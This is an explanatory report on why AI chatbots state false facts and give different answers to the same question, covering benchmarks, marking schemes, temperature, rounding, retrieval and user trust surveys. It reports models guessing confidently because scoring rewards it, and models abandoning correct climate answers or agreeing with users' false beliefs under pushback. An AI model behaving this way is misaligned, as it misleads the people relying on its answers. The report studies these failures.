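| Invented test | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% |
| Chatbot B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 6% |
| Chatbot C | 40 | 12 | 48 | 20% | 12% |

Chatbots A and B each give six wrong answers, but A's rate is six times as high because A knows the answers to so many questions that few are left for it to get wrong. Chatbot C gives twice as many wrong answers as A, but its rate is a third of A's.

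The real models differ in a similar way. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Simple algebra then gives approximate values for the figures that the leaderboard's headlines leave out.

| October 2026 | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
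| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of the three models, but also the most wrong ones. Carbon gave fewer correct answers, but the answers it did give were much more reliable.

These figures are much better than the first results. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. It answered 36% of questions correctly, and about 54% when counting only its right and wrong answers. The equivalent of that second figure for GPT-5 was about 44%. Artificial Analysis has since made the test harder by removing questions that nearly every model could answer. The gains also don't seem to come from companies training on the published questions, since models do equally well on the ones it keeps private.

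The hallucination rates that AI companies publish can be very different from those measured by others. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the company had changed the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. The rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the corrected numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performed. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures are probably lower because they divide errors by a much larger total or come from much easier questions. The newer model does better in both sets of figures.

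### Questions about government services

AA-Omniscience uses questions that only an expert is likely to answer, so its rates may not carry over to questions about benefits or voting. CitizenQuery-UK, the Open Data Institute's dataset, is closer to Full Fact's subject. Its 22,066 questions and answers come from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. A language model wrote them on behalf of invented people of different ages, incomes and UK nations, in the style of questions on forums such as Reddit. The researchers thank Full Fact's Andrew Dudfield for his insights, so the two projects are not fully independent.

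The researchers tested 11 models without web search, seven of them on 7,355 of the questions and the four ChatGPT models on 500. The newest, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025, and some of the others came out in 2024. The scores therefore don't show how current models perform, but the way the models failed is still informative.

The models almost never declined to answer. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* reports abstention rates from 0% for Qwen3-32B to 1.4% for Kimi-K2-Instruct. The software that detected abstentions mistook about one ordinary answer in 150 for a refusal, so only Kimi's figure clearly exceeded that error rate. Showing the models three examples of good answers raised the highest abstention rate to 1.6%. Gemini 3 Flash abstained on 0.8% of these questions. It also often guessed on harder questions from Artificial Analysis, where TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash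 is smart* reports a hallucination rate of 91%.

Some of the resulting errors could cost people money. The Open Data Institute describes Llama 3.1 8B wrongly telling someone that they needed a court order to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate. GPT-OSS-20B got the rules wrong for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died.

To score each reply, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, split it into separate claims and checked each one against the reference answer. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1. The final score combines precision and recall in the same way as the F1 score that DeVerna and colleagues used.

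Average scores ran from 0.75 for Kimi to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, but individual scores varied widely. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, roughly what it would get if 15% of its answers scored zero and the rest scored 0.96. The researchers call this high variance, and the Open Data Institute summarises it by calling the models inconsistent. Full Fact's report uses that word in a different sense. Here, the models answered each question once, at a setting that removes most of the randomness, so the variance is between different questions, not between repeated answers to the same one.

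Automatic scoring of this kind can miss the errors that matter most. If 19 of a reply's 20 claims are supported and the other gives the wrong deadline, its precision is 95%, but a journalist or election official would probably fail it. Recall can also miss omissions, because it counts supported claims without checking that they cover every fact. If the reference answer has ten facts about who can get a benefit and how to apply, a reply with ten correct claims about eligibility alone could have full recall.

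The small judge may also have been lenient. Claude 4.5 Haiku's replies contained on average about 17 more claims than the reference answers, which were only about 500 characters long. For the model's median score to be 0.92, the judge must have counted at least 86% of the claims in a typical reply as supported. Such short reference answers seem unlikely to support so many claims, unless many of the claims were fragments of the same fact. But when the researchers checked 100 outputs by hand, they found only minor differences between the judge's assessments and people's.

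The Open Data Institute concludes that no advice is better than bad advice for questions like these. This seems right when the user can look up the answer in a minute, as with a deadline, but less obvious when the user would otherwise give up. Saying "I don't know" to 15% of questions would improve a model only if it would otherwise have answered most of those questions incorrectly.

### Why training produces false statements

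*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an influential explanation of why models guess. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The paper opens with a small test in which the researchers asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

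Their argument has a part for each stage of training. The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They compare producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a recognition test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Anyone can turn a language model into a test-taker by accepting each statement that the model considers likely enough and rejecting the rest. If E is the set of possible errors and V the set of valid statements, the threshold is a probability of 1/|E|. The model's own error rate then has a lower limit:

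error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the recognition test it gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is a kind of calibration error, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text.

The proof adds the test-taker's error rates on the two halves of the test. In the half made up of errors, it wrongly accepts some false statements, each with a probability above 1/|E|, so the share it accepts is less than the total probability the model gives them. In the other half, it wrongly rejects some valid statements because their probability is too low. Apart from δ, the share it rejects equals the total probability the model gives to all unlikely statements, both false and valid, and the valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E|. The sum counts the probability of each false statement at most once. The factor of 2 appears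 because each error rate covers only half the test.

For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model gets 20% of the recognition test wrong, its rate of false statements must be at least 39% minus δ. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gives a group of statements too much probability can fit its training text better by scaling that probability down.

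The minimum error rate is highest for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, so a model has to guess any birthday it didn't learn from its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning uses an old statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a very large sample appear only once, about a fifth of any further birthdays would probably not be in the sample.

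False answers are not inevitable in a finished chatbot, because the limit applies to models that predict text well. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a false birthday. Such a model would, however, predict ordinary text very poorly.

The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a statement is a fact if it belongs to the kind of documents the model trained on. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it said something true that Wikipedia left out. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that all the training text is valid. Real training text contains errors, so real error rates are expected to be higher.

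That assumption matters for Full Fact's results because an outdated fact was correct when someone wrote it. The theory fits the candidate that chatbots invented in Demos' Scottish test better than an old benefit rate, because facts about a single constituency may appear only once or twice in the training text.

### Why marking schemes reward guesses

The second stage, post-training, is supposed to turn a text predictor into a reliable assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess afterwards because of how the industry tests them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing.

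If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and are 30% sure of the other 40. The first abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 12 more right, and scores about 72. The second model ranks higher on every leaderboard that uses this scoring, and a developer who picks versions by their scores will tend to pick the one that guesses when it is unsure.

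Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are marked instead of adding more specialised tests of hallucination. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so for the model that is 30% sure, a guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and abstaining is better. Over the 100 questions, the cautious model still scores 60, and the guesser falls to 72 − 28 × 3 = −12.

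Artificial Analysis' net score is a mild version of this scheme. It takes off one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking, as the October results show.

| Approximate points per 100 questions | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 |

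The last column is only a rough guide, because the models might have answered fewer questions if they had been told that a mistake would lose them three points. Still, one company could honestly claim to have the best model based on the first column, and another could do so based on the last.

### Objections and tests of the remedy

Penalties for wrong answers do not suit every task. Artificial Analysis (2025) says that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that may fail can be useful in other work, such as writing code. A programmer can test the code by running it, but someone who asks about a registration deadline may not find out that the answer was wrong until the deadline has passed.

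Developers may face commercial pressure as well as pressure from benchmarks. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* suggests that a company whose chatbot visibly admits its limits may lose out to competitors. If users prefer a confident answer, companies could keep rewarding guesses even after every public benchmark had changed its marking. Kalai and colleagues' account is more convincing as an explanation of why developers have had little reason to reduce guessing than as proof that a new marking scheme would be enough.

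Instructing models to abstain when they are unsure does not reliably stop them from guessing either. AA-Omniscience includes this instruction, yet GPT-5 still had a hallucination rate of 81% in November 2025. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' view that models learn to guess during training, since a single instruction may not override what a model has already learned.

By October 2026, a prominent ranking was applying this remedy. Artificial Analysis had made AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong guesses, one of the nine tests in its main index. The guessing rate of Google's models fell from 91% for Gemini 3 Flash to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon in less than a year, and Carbon took first place in the index. The two are different kinds of model, but the size of the drop suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing without giving up a leading position. This was not a controlled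 trial, though, and nobody outside Google can tell whether the company was responding to the penalty.

OpenAI's record is mixed, even though three of its researchers had diagnosed the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed even more than GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra then cut the hallucination rate to 51%, but GPT-6.2 Astra's is 59%. The last two figures come from different versions of the test, so the rise may not be real. However, removing easy questions should affect the hallucination rate less than accuracy, because the rate ignores right answers. There is no sign of further progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

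A penalty can help only if a model has some way to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 research by Kadavath and others which found that models can do this, at least in part. A model's own assessment of its answer, when researchers asked for one, helped predict whether the answer was right, and so did the activity inside the network. So a model may state "It pays £80" without qualification even when its internal activity contains signs that the answer could be wrong.

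Post-training, which makes a model more helpful, can also weaken the link between the probabilities it gives to answers and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's comparison for GPT-4, whose expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. GPT-4 dates from 2023, which makes it very old by current standards, and the comparison used the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, which chatbot users never see.

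Kalai and colleagues report that several standard methods of later training, including training on human ratings, have led models to repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This fits Full Fact's finding that chatbots resisted well-known misinformation. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which training a model on new facts at first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. A company that trains its chatbot on new figures to fix outdated answers could therefore make it more likely to invent other figures.

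A different remedy rewards a model for stating its doubts accurately. In a 2025 paper, Damani and colleagues trained models to give a confidence level with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual point for being right. Under this scheme, a model that is 30% sure of its answer would score an average of 0.3 × (1 − 0.49) − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09 points if it says "30%", but 0.3 × (1 − 0.01) − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27 if it says "90%". The model can still offer its best guess, but it scores best by labelling it as a guess. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse, while their method improved it without reducing accuracy.

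## Why the same question gets different answers

Incentives to guess explain why a chatbot states a doubtful figure as fact, but not why it might say £80 on Sunday and a different figure on Monday. The answer can change because of the random draw that picks each word, rounding inside the company's computers, the web pages that the search finds, changes to the product itself, or differences in what the user types. These causes need different remedies, and one of the simplest makes a chatbot more consistent but no more accurate.

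### Random draws and temperature

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software's random draw favours the likeliest piece of text. If p_i is the model's own probability for piece i, its probability at temperature T is:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

The sum runs over every possible piece, so the new probabilities still add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each one before rescaling, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely pieces. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely piece every time.

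Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "84", the current rate of the invented benefit, and 0.3 to "80", the old one. At temperature 0.5, the squared probabilities are 0.49 and 0.09, so the chance of the old figure falls to 0.09 / 0.58, or about 0.16. The table shows how many wrong answers this model would give on average in 70 daily answers, alongside a second model with the probabilities reversed, perhaps because most of its training text dates from before April.

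| Temperature | Wrong days in 70 if the model favours £84 | Wrong days in 70 if the model favours £80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 42 |
| 1 | 21 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 59 |
| 0 | 0 | 70 |

Lowering the temperature makes the first model more accurate and the second less accurate. At a temperature of 0, both give the same answer every day, but the second model's answer is always wrong. A company could therefore do well on a consistency test by changing one setting, without adding any knowledge to its model.

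Changing the temperature could also change a model's accuracy score. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of cultural values in language models, cites a researcher named Miller's true-or-false example, in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. The score rises because at temperature 0 the model gets full marks on every question where it favors the right answer, even slightly. If the model favored the wrong answer on most questions, the same change would lower the score.

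Experiments confirm that temperature accounts for much of the variation, but not all of it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a test of models that grade other models' answers. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the rate at which GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped between repeated trials fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, while GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of 29 questions, and on one of them the flip rate was 50%.

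Ordinary users usually can't set the temperature, and sometimes developers can't either. GPT-5 had no temperature setting, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same software task on it three times to see how much the results varied. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed from run to run for ten of the task's 43 requirements. A steady average can hide changes in the individual answer that a person asking about a benefit would get.

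### Rounding inside the computer

A model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, which removes random choice, because of how computers add numbers. They store a model's numbers with only a few significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

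*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argued that answers to the same question vary because the number of requests a server handles together changes. Servers process users' questions in batches, which are larger at busy times, and the software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the chatbot at that moment, even though nothing from their conversations passes into it. Many engineers used to blame the order in which parallel processors finish their work. The lab argued that this is mostly wrong, since repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time.

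To test this, the lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 pieces, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that it added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because only the arithmetic had changed.

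Repeatable answers take longer to produce. In a speed test with a smaller model, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 answers, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Companies can offer repeatable answers if they accept slower service, but many still don't promise them. *GYROval* quotes Anthropic's documentation for developers as saying that even at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic".

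Most of the differences are harmless. Both Feynman answers are true, since Queens is part of New York City. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between six and 11 versions of the same program at temperature 0, and all of them worked. They differed in details such as comments and variable names.

Rounding can change which fact a model states only when the model is close to undecided. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how rounding affected the probabilities in four small open models on several kinds of chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, but those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. At temperature 0, a model that gives 0.501 to "84" and 0.499 to "80" could easily switch between them, while one that gives 0.7 and 0.3 almost certainly would not. When the software draws answers at random, rounding adds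 little variation. If rounding lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.69, someone asking once a day would see, on average, less than one extra wrong answer in ten weeks.

Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, are more prone to giving different answers to the same question. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a tiny difference early in the working can change the rest of it, including the final answer. The number and type of chips also affect the answers, so a company that moves a model to new hardware may unintentionally change some of them.

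The closest parallel to Full Fact's repeated questions is *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), which gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics exam problems with known answers, in five separate rounds at temperature 0. Consistency, defined as (5 − a)/5 where a is the number of times the answer changed, averaged about 0.87, or roughly two changes for every three sets of five answers. Rounding may not explain all of these changes, because the questions went through a service that forwards requests to whichever companies host each model, and the hosts' equipment may differ.

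### Different web pages on different days

With search switched on, the model's probabilities depend on which pages the search finds. The results can change overnight as websites publish and remove pages and search engines reorder them. The model also usually writes its own search terms, and randomness in choosing them can lead it to different pages.

Suppose the model gives "84" a probability of 0.98 when the search finds the government's current page, but only 0.05 when it finds last year's news story. If the search finds the old story on ten of 70 days, the chatbot will be wrong on about 11 days, the same total as in the example of random draws at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature would hardly help here, because even at 0 the chatbot would be wrong on all ten days with the old story. The remedy is a search that ranks current pages higher, or a model that checks a page's date before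 repeating a figure.

There is good evidence that the pages a chatbot reads can change its answers. Summaries of fact checks greatly improved the verdicts in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, and chatbots that corrected themselves in Full Fact's earlier trial often cited the new fact check. Neither result shows how often a search finds an outdated page for a settled question about benefits or voting. To measure that, a researcher could save the pages from each day's search and feed the same set to the model repeatedly. Any variation in answers to the same set would have to come from something other than the pages.

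A newly found page may also make a chatbot's answer worse. For example, a chatbot that started finding Stirling Council's outdated page on asylum support could have switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Changes to the product

Unannounced updates are another cause. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

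Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first version of this test contained only prime numbers. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so a change in the default answer looked like a collapse in ability. A small set of civic questions could produce a similarly misleading result if an update made a chatbot add the same caveat about Scotland to every answer.

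Even an update that has nothing to do with facts can change how accurate a chatbot is. In one experiment, researchers retrained models to sound warmer (University of Oxford, 2026). The warm versions were around 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a user's false belief, and their accuracy fell furthest when users expressed sadness or other emotions. Versions retrained to sound colder, as a control, were as accurate as the originals, so the added warmth seems to have caused the errors, rather than retraining itself.

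A chatbot's answers can also vary without any update, because many products route questions between models. If one model gets the benefit right 98% of the time and a cheaper one 60% of the time, and the software sends one question in five to the cheaper model, the product will be right about 90% of the time. These errors would look random to the user. The company can reduce them by changing which questions go to each model, but an outsider who sees only the answers can't easily tell whether an error came from routing or from random variation in a single model's answers.

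### Wording and what the chatbot knows about the user

Two people rarely ask a question in the same words, and small differences in wording can affect the answer. Akimitsu tested this by adding an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each economics problem. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Asking for a complete explanation raised accuracy by about six points.

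These problems were hard enough that the models got only 59% right even without the added passage, so the effect on a simple question about a benefit may be much smaller. But people often include irrelevant details when they ask about their own lives. Someone asking about a benefit may mention a cousin in Scotland or an argument with a landlord, and mentioning the cousin could lead the model to apply the wrong country's rules.

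The language of the question matters too. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London tested five models on climate questions in 13 languages. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili, according to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN news story carried by Global Issues. On these figures, the many people in Britain who speak Urdu at home would get about seven more wrong answers in every hundred by asking in Urdu rather than in English.

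Some products also draw on earlier conversations. The Nerve reports an investigation by Global Witness, a campaign group, which found that chatbots' answers about climate change varied greatly with the information they had about the user. The chatbots showed material denying climate change to users who had expressed doubt about vaccines. If a tester asks such a product the same question from the same account for ten weeks, the later answers may partly depend on the earlier conversations.

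### What happens when the user objects

The UNESCO and UCL report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, also includes a large test of how models respond to pressure from users. UNESCO presented it on 16 November 2026 at the UN climate conference in Antalya. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that the whole project used up to 33 models, nine sets of climate and environmental data, and 656 questions about policy. The best models got 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions right.

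The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting invented evidence. Every model changed its answer on at least some questions, and Global Issues adds that some could be pushed into endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement.

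The share of correct answers fell by 31 to 35 points from around 90%, so the models kept well over half of their correct answers through all the pressure. If eight in ten of the changes came at the first objection, then simple disagreement lowered the share by about 25 to 28 points, or roughly three correct answers in ten. The press coverage makes this sound slightly worse than it is. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model gave up on correct answers after repeated prompting, which could be read as meaning that few correct answers remained.

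That is still a serious weakness, because "I don't think that's right" contains no evidence. Giving way to the invented evidence is easier to excuse, because a model without web search can't look up a study that a user describes, and sometimes the user will be right. A test that challenges only correct answers would also give a perfect score to a model that never changed an answer. A fairer test would challenge wrong answers too and count how many the model corrected, since an ideal model would often change its wrong answers but rarely its right ones.

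Many users probably check a chatbot's answer by asking "Are you sure?" If the answer then changes, the user can't tell whether the new one corrects a mistake or is just a reaction to being questioned. Asking the original question again in a new conversation is a better check, as long as the product doesn't carry over the earlier exchange.

### Disagreement as a sign of doubt

Variation is a fault from the user's point of view, but it also shows roughly how uncertain the model is, even when every answer is worded confidently. A model that gives "84" a probability of 0.99 will almost always repeat that answer, while one that gives it 0.7 will answer differently about 30% of the time.

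In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a widely used method called semantic entropy. The software asks a question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so differences in wording don't count. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. Seven answers of £84 and three of £80 give 0.88, an even split between two answers gives 1, and ten different answers give 3.3. The higher the entropy, the less a user should rely on any one answer. The method needs no reference answer, so a company could run it on any question a user asks.

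A user who asks a question only once doesn't see that the answers vary. A company could generate ten answers internally and add a warning when they disagree, but this would take about ten times as much computing. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how much rounding would change an answer. A similar method might make it possible to warn users about uncertain answers with less computing.

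Semantic entropy fails to detect errors when a model repeats the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of several models by asking each question 15 more times. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 new answers meant the same as the original wrong one. They then measured how well semantic entropy told wrong answers from right ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

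The second result is close to true by definition, because answers that all agree have an entropy of about zero. A score below 0.5 means that the right answers varied more than these wrong ones did. The frequency of such errors matters more. Tan and colleagues compared nine sizes of model and found that errors that varied between attempts became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. So as models improve, a growing share of their remaining mistakes may be ones that asking again does not reveal. The largest model in that comparison had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the trend may not hold for today's strongest models.

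Akimitsu's newer results support the same conclusion. Each model tried each problem ten times without the irrelevant passage, and in about 20% of cases it got all ten wrong. Those cases account for roughly half of the wrong answers in these trials. The models' high consistency scores suggest that they often repeated the same wrong answer, though they may sometimes have given ten different ones. When Akimitsu added the irrelevant passage, the five models with no reasoning mode became less accurate but slightly more consistent, while the models that reason by default became slightly less consistent.

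A second model can catch some of these errors. Qwen2.5-14B repeated a mistake every time on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B did the same on only 9.6% of them. Tan and colleagues used this to build a better detector, which combines internal signals from the model that answered with signals from another model reading the answer. Comparing two chatbots is therefore probably more useful than asking one twice. It probably helps less with outdated facts, such as the name of the pope, which three of the four assistants in the EBU's study got wrong, because different companies train their models on many of the same old pages.

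### Which causes daily questions can separate

The pattern in the daily replies that Full Fact records gives clues about why an answer changed. The table shows the pattern each cause would probably produce and how a tester could confirm that cause.

| Cause | Likely pattern in 70 daily replies | A check that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Errors scattered over the ten weeks | Ask ten times within a few minutes |
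| Rounding | Mostly changes of wording, with a rare change of fact | Repeat at temperature 0 with search off |
| Retrieval | Errors on days when the reply cites an old page | Save the pages and reuse them |
| Product update | A lasting change, often on several questions at once | Ask a fixed model version on the same days |
| Wording | None, if the wording stays the same | Ask several versions on the same day |
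| Pressure | None, if nobody objects to the answer | Add a follow-up that disagrees |

Daily questions are most useful for detecting product updates. If a chatbot is wrong 30% of the time at random, the chance that ten wrong days in a row will start on any given day is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, and the chance of such a run anywhere in a ten-week test is less than one in a thousand. A tester who saw one could be confident that something had changed. The change might be in the search results, but an update would be much more likely if answers to unrelated questions changed on the same day.

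They are worst at distinguishing random draws from routing or from a search that finds different pages on different days, since all three produce errors on scattered days. Links in the replies would help identify retrieval as a cause, but chatbots don't always give them. Nearly every cause in the table could explain an answer that was wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, as well as the incoherent answer that Full Fact found.

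Repeating each question several times on the same day would largely show whether random draws explain the different answers. If a chatbot has a 0.7 probability of answering £84 and a 0.3 probability of answering £80, the chance that ten answers all agree is only about 3%, so asking ten times on Sunday would almost certainly produce both answers. If all ten answers were £80 on Sunday and all ten were £84 on Monday, random draws could not plausibly explain the change. For 22 questions and five chatbots, this would take 1,100 replies a day. Full Fact would not need to do it every day, and software could compare the replies and send fact checkers only those that disagreed.

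## How users judge and use chatbot answers

Full Fact's staff could compare 70 replies to the same question, but most users see one reply and have to decide whether to believe it. Surveys measure how much people say they trust chatbots, but experiments are better evidence on whether a confident wrong answer misleads people, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and can observe how people use them.

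### What people say about their own trust

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) cites a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC in which 58% of the UK public had used a language model and 35% used one at least weekly. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults by the polling company Yonder, in which 51% said they used AI to search the web for information. Some also relied on it for medical (19%), financial (17%) or legal (12%) advice.

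The share of people who trust chatbot answers depends heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as trust. The table includes a YouGov poll, but YouGov's article gives no sample sizes.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, September 2025 | About 2,100 adults who search with AI | Trusting the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent | 47% |
| Enock and Margetts, December 2025 | 2,002 UK adults | Trusting its accuracy at least somewhat, on public services, elections, climate, health or law | 63% to 70% |
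| YouGov | British adults | Six or more out of ten | 14% |
| YouGov | People who use AI daily to find facts | Six or more out of ten | 43% |

These results don't contradict each other, because "at least somewhat" is a lower bar than six out of ten. Enock and Margetts also recruited their respondents through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and 59% had a degree, so their sample may be keener on the technology than the public as a whole.

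Which? sees a "worrying mismatch" between this trust and the quality of the answers. It put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools, and its experts marked the replies for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Overall scores ran from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT, the most widely used, at 64%. One question, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?", contained a deliberate mistake, since the allowance for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't notice, and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, reports that Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected the figure.

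The ISA question is a good test because people do ask questions that contain mistakes. But the researchers who typed it knew the right figure, so the result shows a risk that users could be misled, not that anyone was. The Which? study also doesn't prove a mismatch between users' trust and the tools' performance. Its scores combine five qualities and are not accuracy rates, and trusting a tool that scores 70% to a "reasonable" extent might be about right.

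When YouGov asked about errors, 23% of people who ever use AI to find facts said they encountered hallucinations very or fairly often, and 17% said they had never noticed AI being incorrect or making things up. Among daily users, the figures were 33% and 11%. If a chatbot got only 1% of factual questions wrong, at random, someone who asked it one question a day for a year would have about a 3% chance (0.99³⁶⁵) of never receiving a wrong answer. Most of the daily users who had never noticed an error have therefore probably received one, unless they started recently or ask only easy questions.

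Self-reports can't measure how often chatbots mislead people, because someone who believes a false answer doesn't know there is an error to report. A rise in reported hallucinations could mean that chatbots had got worse or that users had become more careful.

People's accounts of their own checking are also unreliable. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. But in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment that recorded clicks, 189 of 308 participants never opened any of the sources offered. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) compared participants' reports with their own clicks. Participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have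 counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

### Whether readers can spot a wrong answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from its text alone. The 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities.

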